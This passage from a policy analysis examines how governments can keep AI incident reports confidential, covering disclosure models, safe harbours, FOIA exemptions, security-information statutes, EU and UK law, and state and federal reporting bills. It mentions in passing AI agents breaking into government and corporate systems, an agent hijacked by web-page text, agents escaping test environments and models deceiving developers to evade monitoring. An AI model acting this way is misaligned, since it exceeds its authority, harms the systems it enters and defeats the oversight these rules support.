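Staying silent is also risky, which the basic model ignores. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind it (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Suppose the worst incident has a 30% chance of coming out anyway, and the company would then lose an extra 20 for having hidden it. Silence then carries an expected loss of 6. Avoiding that loss and receiving help worth 3 makes reporting worth 9 to the developer, against an expected loss of 8 under consultation, so it would report even without a veto. According to GovAI's brief, the public has learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from the developers. The more often others reveal incidents, the less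 a government needs to offer in return for a report.

Finally, *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance of release, so one well-known leak could raise it for every company, including those whose agreements the agency has always honoured. The estimate also depends on how far public-records law allows the agency to keep its promise.

### When reporting is compulsory

If a law requires reports and developers obey it, an agency no longer has to promise secrecy to get them, but developers can still choose how much to say. Suppose all three incidents now produce a report, but a developer facing too high an expected cost submits a bare one, worth half as much as a frank one. With the same numbers as before, notice produces a value of 26, consultation 20 and consent 15.

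Compulsory reporting adds nothing under a consent rule, which already brought in all three reports. It helps most under a notice rule, because two bare reports that the agency can pass on are much better than none. Notice still does better than consultation as long as a bare report keeps more than about a sixth of its value. Defenders of a consent right would have to show that nearly all of a report's value depends on candour and that developers easily become less candid.

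There is some evidence that legal duties to report can be ineffective. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a formal model of how AI vendors respond to oversight, measures a reporting duty by the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in a usable form. A duty that is narrow, widely ignored or poorly followed up does little in that model. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that answered an American safety regulator's requests with confusing language and denied defects, in one case before recalling vehicles for the same fault.

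Compulsion could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. Similarly, a company that expected to publish everything it found might search its old logs less. OpenAI found its agent's intrusion into the Australian government portal during a review of 50 petabytes of data, according to The Straits Times.

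These problems are real, but secrecy is only one way to address them. GovAI's brief proposes rules that would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to the company that runs it. Combined with independent investigations, these rules would make it riskier for a company to leave out an awkward fact, because an investigator could find it in the logs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments support independent incident databases and use them to cross-check what companies report. Cross-checking only helps with incidents that leave some trace outside the company.

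Compulsory reporting can ease a company's fear of being the only one to report incidents, because it exposes every company to the same risk. This may be part of why OpenAI's Chris Lehane supported reporting rules in legislation or regulation, although OpenAI was also under pressure from Australia at the time over its late notification.

Some proposals mix the two systems. One in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reporting mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but leave it voluntary for near misses and operational failures. In terms of the model, a government could offer strong secrecy for the voluntary reports and keep the right to release the mandatory ones. GovAI's plan to make near-miss reporting mandatory too would in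 theory give the government more reports, but when an event harmed nobody, there is often no victim to notice that it went unreported. Sidhu and colleagues still see two open problems, which are how much reporting to make mandatory and how best to support voluntary reporting of the rest.

### Fear of publicity or fear of liability

The argument for secrecy depends on the assumption that developers do not report incidents because they fear publication. If they mainly fear lawsuits and penalties, a promise not to publish may encourage much less reporting than it seems to, since regulators can still act on a secret report and courts can still demand the company's own records.

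Liability can distort a company's response to an incident before anyone writes a report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how insurers and their customers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers after an incident, and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It finds evidence of this in cyber insurance and sees no reason why AI should be different. A company that does this has no candid analysis to share, so a consent right over the report comes too late to help.

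Fears about rivals and reputation call for a remedy other than immunity from fines, which cannot protect a training method once a competitor has read about it. Wei and Heim suggest that competition among AI companies may inhibit voluntary reporting, and note that developers are already reluctant to share data about their models. They also find that individual employees hold back mainly because they fear reprisals or damage to their reputation, and that these fears persist even when reports are anonymous. If companies are similar, even a guarantee of secrecy may not persuade them to report.

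No one seems to have measured how much each fear matters to AI developers, and Kolt and colleagues do not rank the four fears they discuss. The wiki episode fits a concern for reputation, but it also fits OpenAI's own account that it had no clear criteria for reporting unauthorised behaviour short of a security breach. Clear criteria would fix that problem without a promise of secrecy.

Whether a safe harbour could replace secrecy depends on how much of the cost of release is legal exposure. In the model's worst incident, release would cost the developer 20. Suppose 15 of this is legal exposure and 5 is damage to its reputation and trade secrets. A safe harbour that removed the legal exposure would leave an expected cost of 2 under consultation, so the developer would report and the government could drop the veto. If the proportions are reversed, the safe harbour would leave an expected cost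 of 6, and the developer would stay silent.

### Does immunity remove accountability?

A safe harbour has an advantage over secrecy because it lets the government warn people. Kolt and colleagues favoured safe harbours two years before GovAI proposed piloting them.

The main objection to immunity is that a developer that skipped basic precautions could avoid any penalty by promptly reporting an incident. Its more careful rivals would have paid for precautions they could also have skipped. If immunity also covered private lawsuits, victims would in effect give up compensation so that the government could get information.

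Supporters of safe harbours reply that a penalty does not deter vendors if it is never triggered. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* offers a way to compare the two claims. In its model, a vendor takes more care as its exposure rises, where exposure is the chance that a usable report reaches the regulator multiplied by the size of the resulting enforcement. If 20% of incidents reach the regulator and the penalty is 10, the average exposure is 2. If a safe harbour halves the penalty but raises the share of reported incidents to 60%, exposure rises to 3 and the vendor takes more care. With full immunity, the exposure from reporting is zero however many reports come in. Both sides can therefore be right. A reduced penalty can improve safety if it attracts enough reports, and halving it does so only if reports more than double.

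A narrow safe harbour can answer part of the objection. The government can't use the report itself as evidence, but it can prove its case by other means, such as server logs. A company then gains little protection by confessing to something investigators could easily find, but can report what they couldn't find at little risk. Kolt and colleagues would also penalise companies that misreport, negligently or deliberately. Brundage and colleagues, writing about protection for safety researchers and auditors, want safe harbours to depend on good practice and to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

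The other part of the answer is to keep liability for actual harm. In the same formal model, a separate penalty for realised harm makes vendors more careful, and its direct effect does not depend on how much evidence the vendor lets outsiders see. A government could therefore waive penalties for near misses, where there is nobody to compensate, and leave victims free to sue when an incident hurts them. Wei and Heim report a consensus in the literature that companies and staff should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

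Secrecy also weakens accountability. When a regulator fines a developer under a nondisclosure agreement, the public cannot judge whether the fine was adequate, or even know that there was one. Under a safe harbour without secrecy, the developer escapes the fine, but customers and legislators can still react to what it did. Combining full secrecy with full immunity removes the pressure of both fines and public reaction, and a developer negotiating its own terms would naturally ask for that combination.

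Wei and Heim doubt that a single system can serve both learning and accountability, and suggest separate ones. A body with no power to punish could collect candid reports, while a regulator handled serious harm. The coordinated-disclosure proposal lists the same advantage for NIST, which might worry companies less because it is not a regulator. But developers will treat the two bodies as one if they share all their information, and the regulator may miss a dangerous pattern the other body has already found if they share none.

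A pilot of the kind GovAI's brief recommends could help show which fear matters more, if the government changed one protection at a time. It could offer some developers a reduced penalty and others a consent right, then compare how many reports arrive, how soon and how complete they are. With only a handful of leading developers, the results would be rough, and each company would know which offer it had received. Offering every developer both protections would probably produce more reports, but it would be unclear which protection had produced them.

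## What public-records law lets a government promise

An agency's contract to keep an incident report secret does not bind the rest of the government. It cannot cancel demands for the report from legislators, courts or the public, or any legal duty the agency has to warn someone in danger. In the United States, however, a promise of secrecy helps determine whether public-records law exempts the report from release, so it can protect the report more than the contract alone would.

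### The exemption for confidential business information

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency must release records to anyone who asks unless one of nine exemptions applies. The fourth covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person. The Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) is the leading decision on what "confidential" means. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop earned from food stamps. The lower courts applied a test that an appeals court had devised in 1974 and ordered the department to release the figures because publication would not cause the shops "substantial competitive harm".

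The justices abandoned that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether information can qualify without an assurance. A nondisclosure agreement avoids that question by providing one.

The vote in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog, and the dissenters would still have required some showing of harm. FOIA has had a similar requirement since 2016, though the newspaper's request predated it. Agencies may now withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In 2022, a federal appeals court held in *Seife v. FDA* that this exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests.

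Parts of an incident report may not be commercial information. In 2023, in a case over a request for the names of companies that supplied execution drugs, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that information is not commercial merely because its release could lose a company business. A description of a training method would easily count as commercial. It is harder to argue that a timeline showing staff ignored an alert for a month does, even though its release might harm the developer more.

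The exemption also covers only what the agency obtained from someone else. If CAISI's engineers write their own notes on a flaw, those notes fall outside it unless they reveal what a company submitted. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, however, a federal laboratory can protect its own results for up to five years if they would have been confidential coming from the company. NIST used these agreements for its AI safety consortium in 2024, but it is unclear whether its testing agreements with developers take the same form.

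Qualified disclosure gives developers a narrower assurance. Justice Department guidance issued after the 2019 decision tells agencies to consider whether the government indicated, when it received the information, that it would publish it. A clause promising a public summary after 60 days would therefore remove protection from the information in the summary, but not from the parts the agency agreed to keep private. Vague language poses less risk to developers. In a 2023 case about documents Boeing had given the aviation regulator, a court held that broad promises of transparency did not amount to a statement that the documents would become public, according to *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a note for AI companies by the law firm Baker Botts. The White House's call for full transparency after Anthropic's disclosures would probably not remove a report's protection either.

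If a journalist asks for CAISSI's file on the Alder incident after day 60, the results under the two agreements will probably differ less than their names suggest.

| Item in the file | Nondisclosure | Qualified disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's account of the root cause | CAISSI can probably withhold it | CAISSI can probably withhold it if Alder marked it and CAISSI accepted the marking |
| The date on which Alder discovered the login | Doubtful, because a date may not be commercial information | CAISSI probably has to release it if the agreement said it would publish the timeline |
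| CAISSI's own notes on reproducing the flaw | Exempt only where they reveal what Alder or Birch submitted, or under another exemption | The same |
| Activity logs that officials read on Alder's computers without copying | Usually not an agency record, so there is nothing to request | The same |

Even where the exemption applies, it only permits the agency to withhold information. The Trade Secrets Act prohibits release, and officials who leak can face criminal charges under it. Baker Botts points out that the Act covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", so a new AI transparency statute could authorise disclosures that a developer thought were illegal. Some statutes already authorise such disclosures by other agencies. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may reveal pesticide formulas, although the Food and Drug Administration may not reveal how companies manufacture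 drugs.

### Executive Order 12600 as a consultation right

President Reagan's *Executive Order 12600* (1987) requires federal agencies to consult companies before releasing their confidential information under FOIA. A company can mark information as commercially sensitive when submitting it. If someone later requests the record and the agency concludes that it may have to disclose it, the agency notifies the company and gives it a reasonable time to object to the release of specific portions. The agency must give those objections "careful consideration". If it rejects them, it sends the company a brief written explanation some days before the release.

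This procedure, which the Justice Department described in 1987 as an entitlement to notice and an opportunity to object, closely resembles the release procedure that a qualified disclosure agreement would need. A developer that accepts a right to be consulted rather than a veto therefore gives up less than it seems to, at least for FOIA requests, because a veto would not have been fully binding anyway.

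Notice alone can be valuable. In the food-stamp case, the Department of Agriculture lost at trial and chose not to appeal. But it alerted the retailers, and a trade association representing them took over the case and won in the Supreme Court.

The order has gaps, and an agreement about incident reports could fill them:

- It applies only when someone requests records under FOIA. An agency that wants to warn another developer or send the report to a foreign government does not have to follow it.
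- It still defines protected information by the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2019. On a literal reading, an agency could hold information that is now confidential under FOIA without owing the company any notice.
- Agencies can skip the notice in some cases, for example when a company had the chance to mark the information and didn't.
- It creates no right that a company can enforce in court.

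The last gap matters less than it appears to, because agencies put the procedure into their own regulations, which bind them, and a company can sue under general administrative law to stop a release that would violate the Trade Secrets Act. Such a "reverse FOIA" suit can get a developer a court order before the information is released, which an ordinary breach-of-contract claim against the federal government generally can't.

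The consultation covers only whoever submitted the information. If a journalist requests Alder's report, CAISSI has to consult Alder. But the order gives no right to comment to the foreign tax agency whose server Alder's agent entered, even though the report describes a weakness in the agency's systems.

### Legislators, courts and people in danger

FOIA's exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold anything from Congress. A committee can subpoena an agency's files, and members cannot be prosecuted for what they reveal in debate. Committees often agree to limits, such as reading documents in a closed room, but the agency cannot promise a developer that they will.

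Private lawsuits are probably a more common threat, since victims can demand the company's copy of the report. American evidence rules generally allow a party to use an opponent's statements against it. The rules stop plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but many courts still admit the investigation that led to the repairs. A company's frank account of what went wrong can therefore become evidence against it.

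Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, which keeps them out of court. But most federal appeals courts treat giving them to the government as a waiver of the privilege, sometimes even when the agency signed a confidentiality agreement. A developer that gives an agency its lawyers' review of an incident may therefore lose the right to keep it from plaintiffs. Judges can issue protective orders that let the parties see a document but not publish it. These orders protect trade secrets fairly well but do little to reduce liability.

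A duty to warn can completely override a promise of confidentiality. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, authorities that know of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life must take reasonable steps to prevent it. A British or European agency that kept silent to honor a contract could violate that duty. The US Constitution creates no equally general duty, so an American agency's power and obligation to warn depend more on its own statute or on the agreement's exceptions. An agreement's emergency override therefore matters more in the United States than in Europe.

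### When a promise becomes property

A promise of secrecy can also constrain future legislators, because trade secrets count as property in American law. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the EPA health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to publish such data. Whether publishing the data would be a "taking" of Monsanto's property, for which the Constitution requires compensation, depended on what the government had promised when it received the data.

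| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing explicit | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The law stated when the EPA could disclose data | No |

The guarantee in the middle period gave Monsanto what the Court called a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. The Trade Secrets Act, which already applied in the first period, created no such expectation because it punishes only unauthorised disclosure. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the first period and thought that publishing even the oldest data would be a taking.

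An AI developer with a nondisclosure agreement would resemble Monsanto in the middle period. If Congress later required publication of incident reports, the developer could claim compensation for any trade secrets in the reports it had already submitted. A developer with a qualified disclosure agreement would resemble Monsanto after 1978, because it would have known the conditions for disclosure when it submitted the report.

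The cost of a broad promise is limited, however, because the claim covers only trade secrets submitted under the old promise. A claim over a timeline or a list of victims would usually be worth nothing, though one over a valuable training method could be worth a great deal. A government could protect itself further by stating in each agreement that later legislation may change the disclosure rules.

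*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) applies this argument to AI transparency bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. As they stood in September 2025, the bills would have required developers to publish safety protocols for their most advanced models, but allowed them to remove trade secrets without requiring anyone to check the removals. Hattingh objects that companies could hide information the public needs and might come to expect permanent secrecy. They could then claim that a later, stricter law takes their property.

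Part of the evidence for this is a 2002 federal appeals court decision about a state law that allowed publication of tobacco ingredients. The court found that Philip Morris had a reasonable expectation of secrecy even without an explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. If tradition can create that expectation, a few years of unchecked removals might too. Hattingh proposes barring companies from withholding a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting state attorneys general challenge removals.

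The danger is probably smaller than this. Permission to leave something out of a public document is different from a government's promise to keep it secret, and the Supreme Court held in Monsanto that a general law against unauthorised disclosure was not an assurance of confidentiality. AI also has no long tradition of legal secrecy comparable to tobacco's. The Court left the pesticide law in force because Monsanto could seek compensation, although Hattingh describes it as having struck down part of the law. A broad promise by the federal government therefore makes later disclosure more expensive, but not impossible. A state that offers no way to claim compensation is in a weaker position.

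The government's position is also uncertain. Monsanto lost its claim over the newest data partly because it had submitted them in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisin growers, holding that selling produce is not a special government benefit. A developer could argue the same about selling AI models, though the argument would be weaker for voluntary reports, because nobody compels a company to submit them. An incident-reporting agreement could easily include an equivalent of Hattingh's proposed clause, which would have little downside even if the risk is small.

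### Statutory shields for security information

Three federal laws protect security information more strongly than a contract can. Congress wrote them for cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, so they cover only some AI incidents.

The oldest of the three laws, from 2002, protects information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security. The second, from 2015, encourages companies to share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address, with the government and each other. The third, from 2022, will require companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The terms of the 2002 law come from the U.S. Code (2024), those of the 2015 law from the code's sections on sharing threat indicators (U.S. Code), and those of the 2022 law from the code's *Information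 shared with or provided to the Federal Government*.

| | 2002 infrastructure law | 2015 sharing law | 2022 reporting law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Exempt, including from state and local laws | Exempt; agencies have no discretion to release | Exempt, including from state and local laws |
| Lawsuits | Nobody may use the information directly in a civil case without the company's written consent | Nobody may sue a company for sharing in line with the law | Courts cannot admit the report or order its disclosure |
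| Regulators | Reports do not satisfy other reporting duties | No use to regulate companies' lawful activities | No enforcement based solely on the report, with an exception for agencies that accept it in place of their own |
| Sharing within government | Only for the law's purposes, with exceptions for criminal cases and Congress | With all relevant agencies, automatically where possible | With relevant agencies within 24 hours |
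| Warnings to others | Allowed, if the source stays protected | Allowed for security purposes | Required where useful, without naming the victim |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with no expiry date | Expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it | Waiting for a final rule |

None of these laws gives a company a veto over warnings. The 2002 law comes closest to a middle ground between the two kinds of agreement. A company must consent in writing before officials use its information for unrelated purposes, and an official who leaks it can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. But the government may still warn other companies or the public if it hides the source and leaves out proprietary details. If such a law had covered the Alder incident, CAISSI could have warned the tax agency without identifying Alder, despite Alder's refusal.

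The 2002 law protects information only if a company submits it to the Department of Homeland Security with a written statement that the submission is voluntary and that the company expects protection. A report sent only to CAISSI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, would not qualify. The law also lets officials use anything they learn independently.

The 2022 law deals most directly with the fear that a frank report will end up as evidence. Courts cannot admit the report or any draft or message that the company created solely to prepare it. The law does not protect the underlying records, such as server logs and emails from the time of the incident. A plaintiff can therefore still use those records to prove what happened, but not the company's own summary of its mistakes. This protection is close to the narrow safe harbour that lets a government prove its case by other means, but it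 also applies to private lawsuits.

All three laws also provide that submitting information does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. A contract with an agency cannot reliably preserve these protections, because it does not bind the courts that decide whether they were waived.

It is uncertain how far these laws cover AI incidents. Alder's flaw would probably count under the 2015 law, because web page text that takes control of an agent is a way to defeat a security measure. The fake murder tip and the visa forms fit that law badly, since nobody attacked Anthropic or the organisations that received them. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that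 he still wants Congress to add AI-specific threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training on its outputs.

The 2022 law does not yet require anyone to report. CISA, the agency that will receive the reports, missed a September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. The final rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

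### Did companies rely on the shields?

The lapse of the 2015 law provides a rough natural experiment. When the law expired on 1 October 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, American companies immediately lost their legal protection for sharing threat data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). If companies share only because the law protects them, sharing should have collapsed.

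Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the law's expiry seems to have had a limited effect on data sharing. Daniel told Roll Call a year after the expiry that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Denis Calderone, the chief technology officer of a security company, says in Alger (2026), *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, that some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned. Both accounts could be true if established members kept sharing while more cautious companies stopped. Neither man offers figures, and Calderone's company has an interest in the subject.

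The experiment is also weaker than it looks because companies had reason to expect Congress to restore the law. Congress did so in February 2026, after a second brief lapse, and made the renewal retroactive, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that shared data during the gap were betting that the protection would return, and the result might have been different if it had disappeared for good.

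Legal protection was not enough to make companies contribute much to the government's sharing system. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) reports that the system mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, although the law's protections had not changed. Companies may instead be using those protections to share with each other, which they may find more useful.

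Cyber threat data is easier to share than an AI incident report, because a malicious web address reveals little about the company that noticed it, while an incident report describes the developer's own failure. A developer might therefore care far more about legal protection than the companies sharing threat data did. The 2002 law has never lapsed, so it provides no comparable test, and the 2022 law has not yet brought in any compulsory reports.

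On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to extend the 2015 law for ten years, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House included the extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants new limits on government contact with social media companies in return for an extension. The dispute also affects AI directly. Industry groups said that the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities depends on the law's protections (Federal News Network, 2026, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*).

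A statute protects an AI developer's incident report more strongly than a contract does, but a temporary statute can expire while the agency still holds the report. An agreement that relies on a temporary law should state what happens to existing reports when the law expires.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under Regulation 1049/2001 on public access to documents, EU institutions must also consult a company or other third party when someone requests a document that came from it. The consultation covers whether an exception applies, and it isn't required if the answer is already clear. The institution decides whether to release the document, but the Commission's 2001 rules for carrying out the regulation gave the third party at least five working days to reply first.

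The EU's exceptions work differently from those in FOIA. An EU institution must refuse access if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A serious AI incident could well meet that condition, so a European agency should not promise a developer that commercial sensitivity will always prevail. The company also has to explain the harm. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected a drug company's argument that clinical study reports are confidential as a general rule, and held that the company had to show how releasing particular passages would hurt it.

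Under the regulation, EU institutions may release certain classified documents only with the originator's consent, but the originators it lists are EU bodies, member states, other countries and international organisations, not companies. If a developer gave an incident report to a national government, which then classified a document based on it and sent it to an EU institution, the government could block release but the developer could not. Member states have a weaker right over their unclassified documents. They can ask an institution not to release one without their agreement, but the EU's highest court held in 2007 that they must justify a refusal using the regulation's own exceptions.

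The AI Act adds confidentiality rules for information that authorities receive under it, but a request to an EU institution still raises the questions above.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The Act exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else if releasing it would allow that person to sue for breach of confidence. It also exempts trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The code of practice under the Act recommends consulting affected third parties but leaves the decision on release to the authority.

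A nondisclosure agreement helps with the first exemption because it shows that the developer gave the information in confidence. Its limits are similar to those in the United States. The information must really be confidential, so labelling a trivial document confidential does not protect it. The exemption does not cover an analysis written by the institute's own staff, because the analysis did not come from the developer. It also does not apply if someone could defend the release in court as in the public interest, because there would then be no actionable breach of confidence.

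English judges have accepted that defence for faulty technology. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a breathalyser manufacturer leaked internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of its machines, which the police were using to prosecute drivers. The Court of Appeal accepted that the documents were confidential but allowed a newspaper to publish them, because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions. If an incident report revealed a similar fault in a system that the police or hospitals were using, the developer could not count on a British confidentiality agreement to keep the report secret.

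## Confidentiality rules in AI incident laws and official reporting channels

A developer that volunteers an incident report can negotiate over who else will read it, but when a law requires the report, the legislature has already settled most of those terms. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents, the EU had its AI Act, and Congress had at least two bills before it. Most of these laws and bills keep reports from the public but let officials share them with other officials without telling the developer.

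### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. Its reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

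The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not require it to give the root cause, the safeguards that failed or what staff knew, the details a company would most want to keep private.

The Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general may each send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They do not have to tell the developer before or after they share a report. Unless the developer marked its trade secrets when it filed the report, officials may have to guess which sentences contain them.

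The list of recipients does not include other developers or victims. Officials could probably still warn them in their own words, but the reporting section does not require it.

Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public-records law. The exemption does not bind the federal government, so a copy sent to a federal agency falls under federal rules. It also does not cover 24-hour warnings sent straight to the police. Police forces usually have their own exemptions for investigations, but these warnings, which concern the most urgent incidents, still have the least explicit protection.

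From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The early reports may contain very little. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026), none of the known cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments has clearly met the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

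An agreement with a developer about its own incident report would not cover reports from other people. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, and officials can pass on reports from employees protected by the state's whistleblower rules.

Federal terms could also replace California's without any change to SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rules, even if they don't require any report to California.

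### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta. Both use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. New York's first version counted only much larger harms, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the legislature adopted California's definition in the final amendments.

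New York and Illinois may also have copied California's rules on forwarding reports, but similar definitions don't guarantee it. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting the sharing of a related kind of document, companies' assessments of the risks from their internal use of AI. They warn of such information being "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They argue that the restriction wastes most of the value of collecting the information, because the federal government is usually better placed to act on it.

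Three of the shared definition's four categories require actual harm, such as a bodily injury caused by the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law would probably neither require nor specifically protect a company's report to California about something like the visa applications.

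### Two federal bills

No federal law clearly requires developers to report when an AI system breaks out of its limits. Two House bills from the summer of 2026 would change that, and they treat confidentiality very differently.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), written by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would apply to developers whose models the Secretary of Commerce designates as posing significant risks to national security or public safety. They would have to report incidents within seven days, or sooner if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill covers attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, and serious incidents that only luck or a third party prevented. Reports would have to include any known safeguard failure and the date the company discovered the problem.

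In exchange, the bill would exempt reports from federal, state and local public-records laws. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish that developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Victims and prosecutors could still rely on evidence they found independently. The ban on using a report in court protects only the company that filed it. If Alder reported a fault in its browsing tool, a victim suing the tool's manufacturer might still obtain the report.

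Commerce could share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and the same limits would bind every agency that received them. California's reporting section has no equivalent. When a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform the two party leaders in each chamber of Congress and the chairs of six committees. The Secretary would not necessarily have to give them the report itself.

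The bill also preserves the government's power to use reports to prevent risks to national security or public safety, which presumably includes warning other companies. It does not require a public summary, so the public might learn of an incident only from a victim, a leak or a member of Congress. The bill's combination of secrecy and immunity is close to what a developer would choose for itself. The main checks on developers are that they can still be held liable based on independent evidence and that they face penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to report.

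Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law-enforcement agency. Its definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's because it would include stolen model weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt.

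Developers would submit these reports "confidentially", and the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive them, so dozens of state offices might hold copies, each subject to its own state's public-records law. Attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the reporting rules, and the bill's reporting section does not limit how else they could use the information.

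The bill's public-records exemption covers the assessment reports that independent auditors would write about the largest developers, but it does not mention incident reports, perhaps because of a drafting oversight. To withhold incident reports, Commerce would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information, which might not cover a timeline of what staff knew.

The bill would let developers redact trade secrets and security details from the audits and safety reports they had to publish, if they explained why. For the independent assessments of the largest developers, federal or state officials who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. This review is the closest the bill comes to letting anyone dispute specific wording, and it does not cover incident reports.

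The public would see incident reports only as anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report to Congress and the president, starting by January 2028. This limit fits awkwardly with how Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, promoted the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes her calling OpenAI's breakout that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, a report on the breakout would have stayed with Commerce and the participating attorneys general.

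An emergency could lead to wider disclosure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk by issuing an order that names the developer and describes the danger. Congress would receive every such order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

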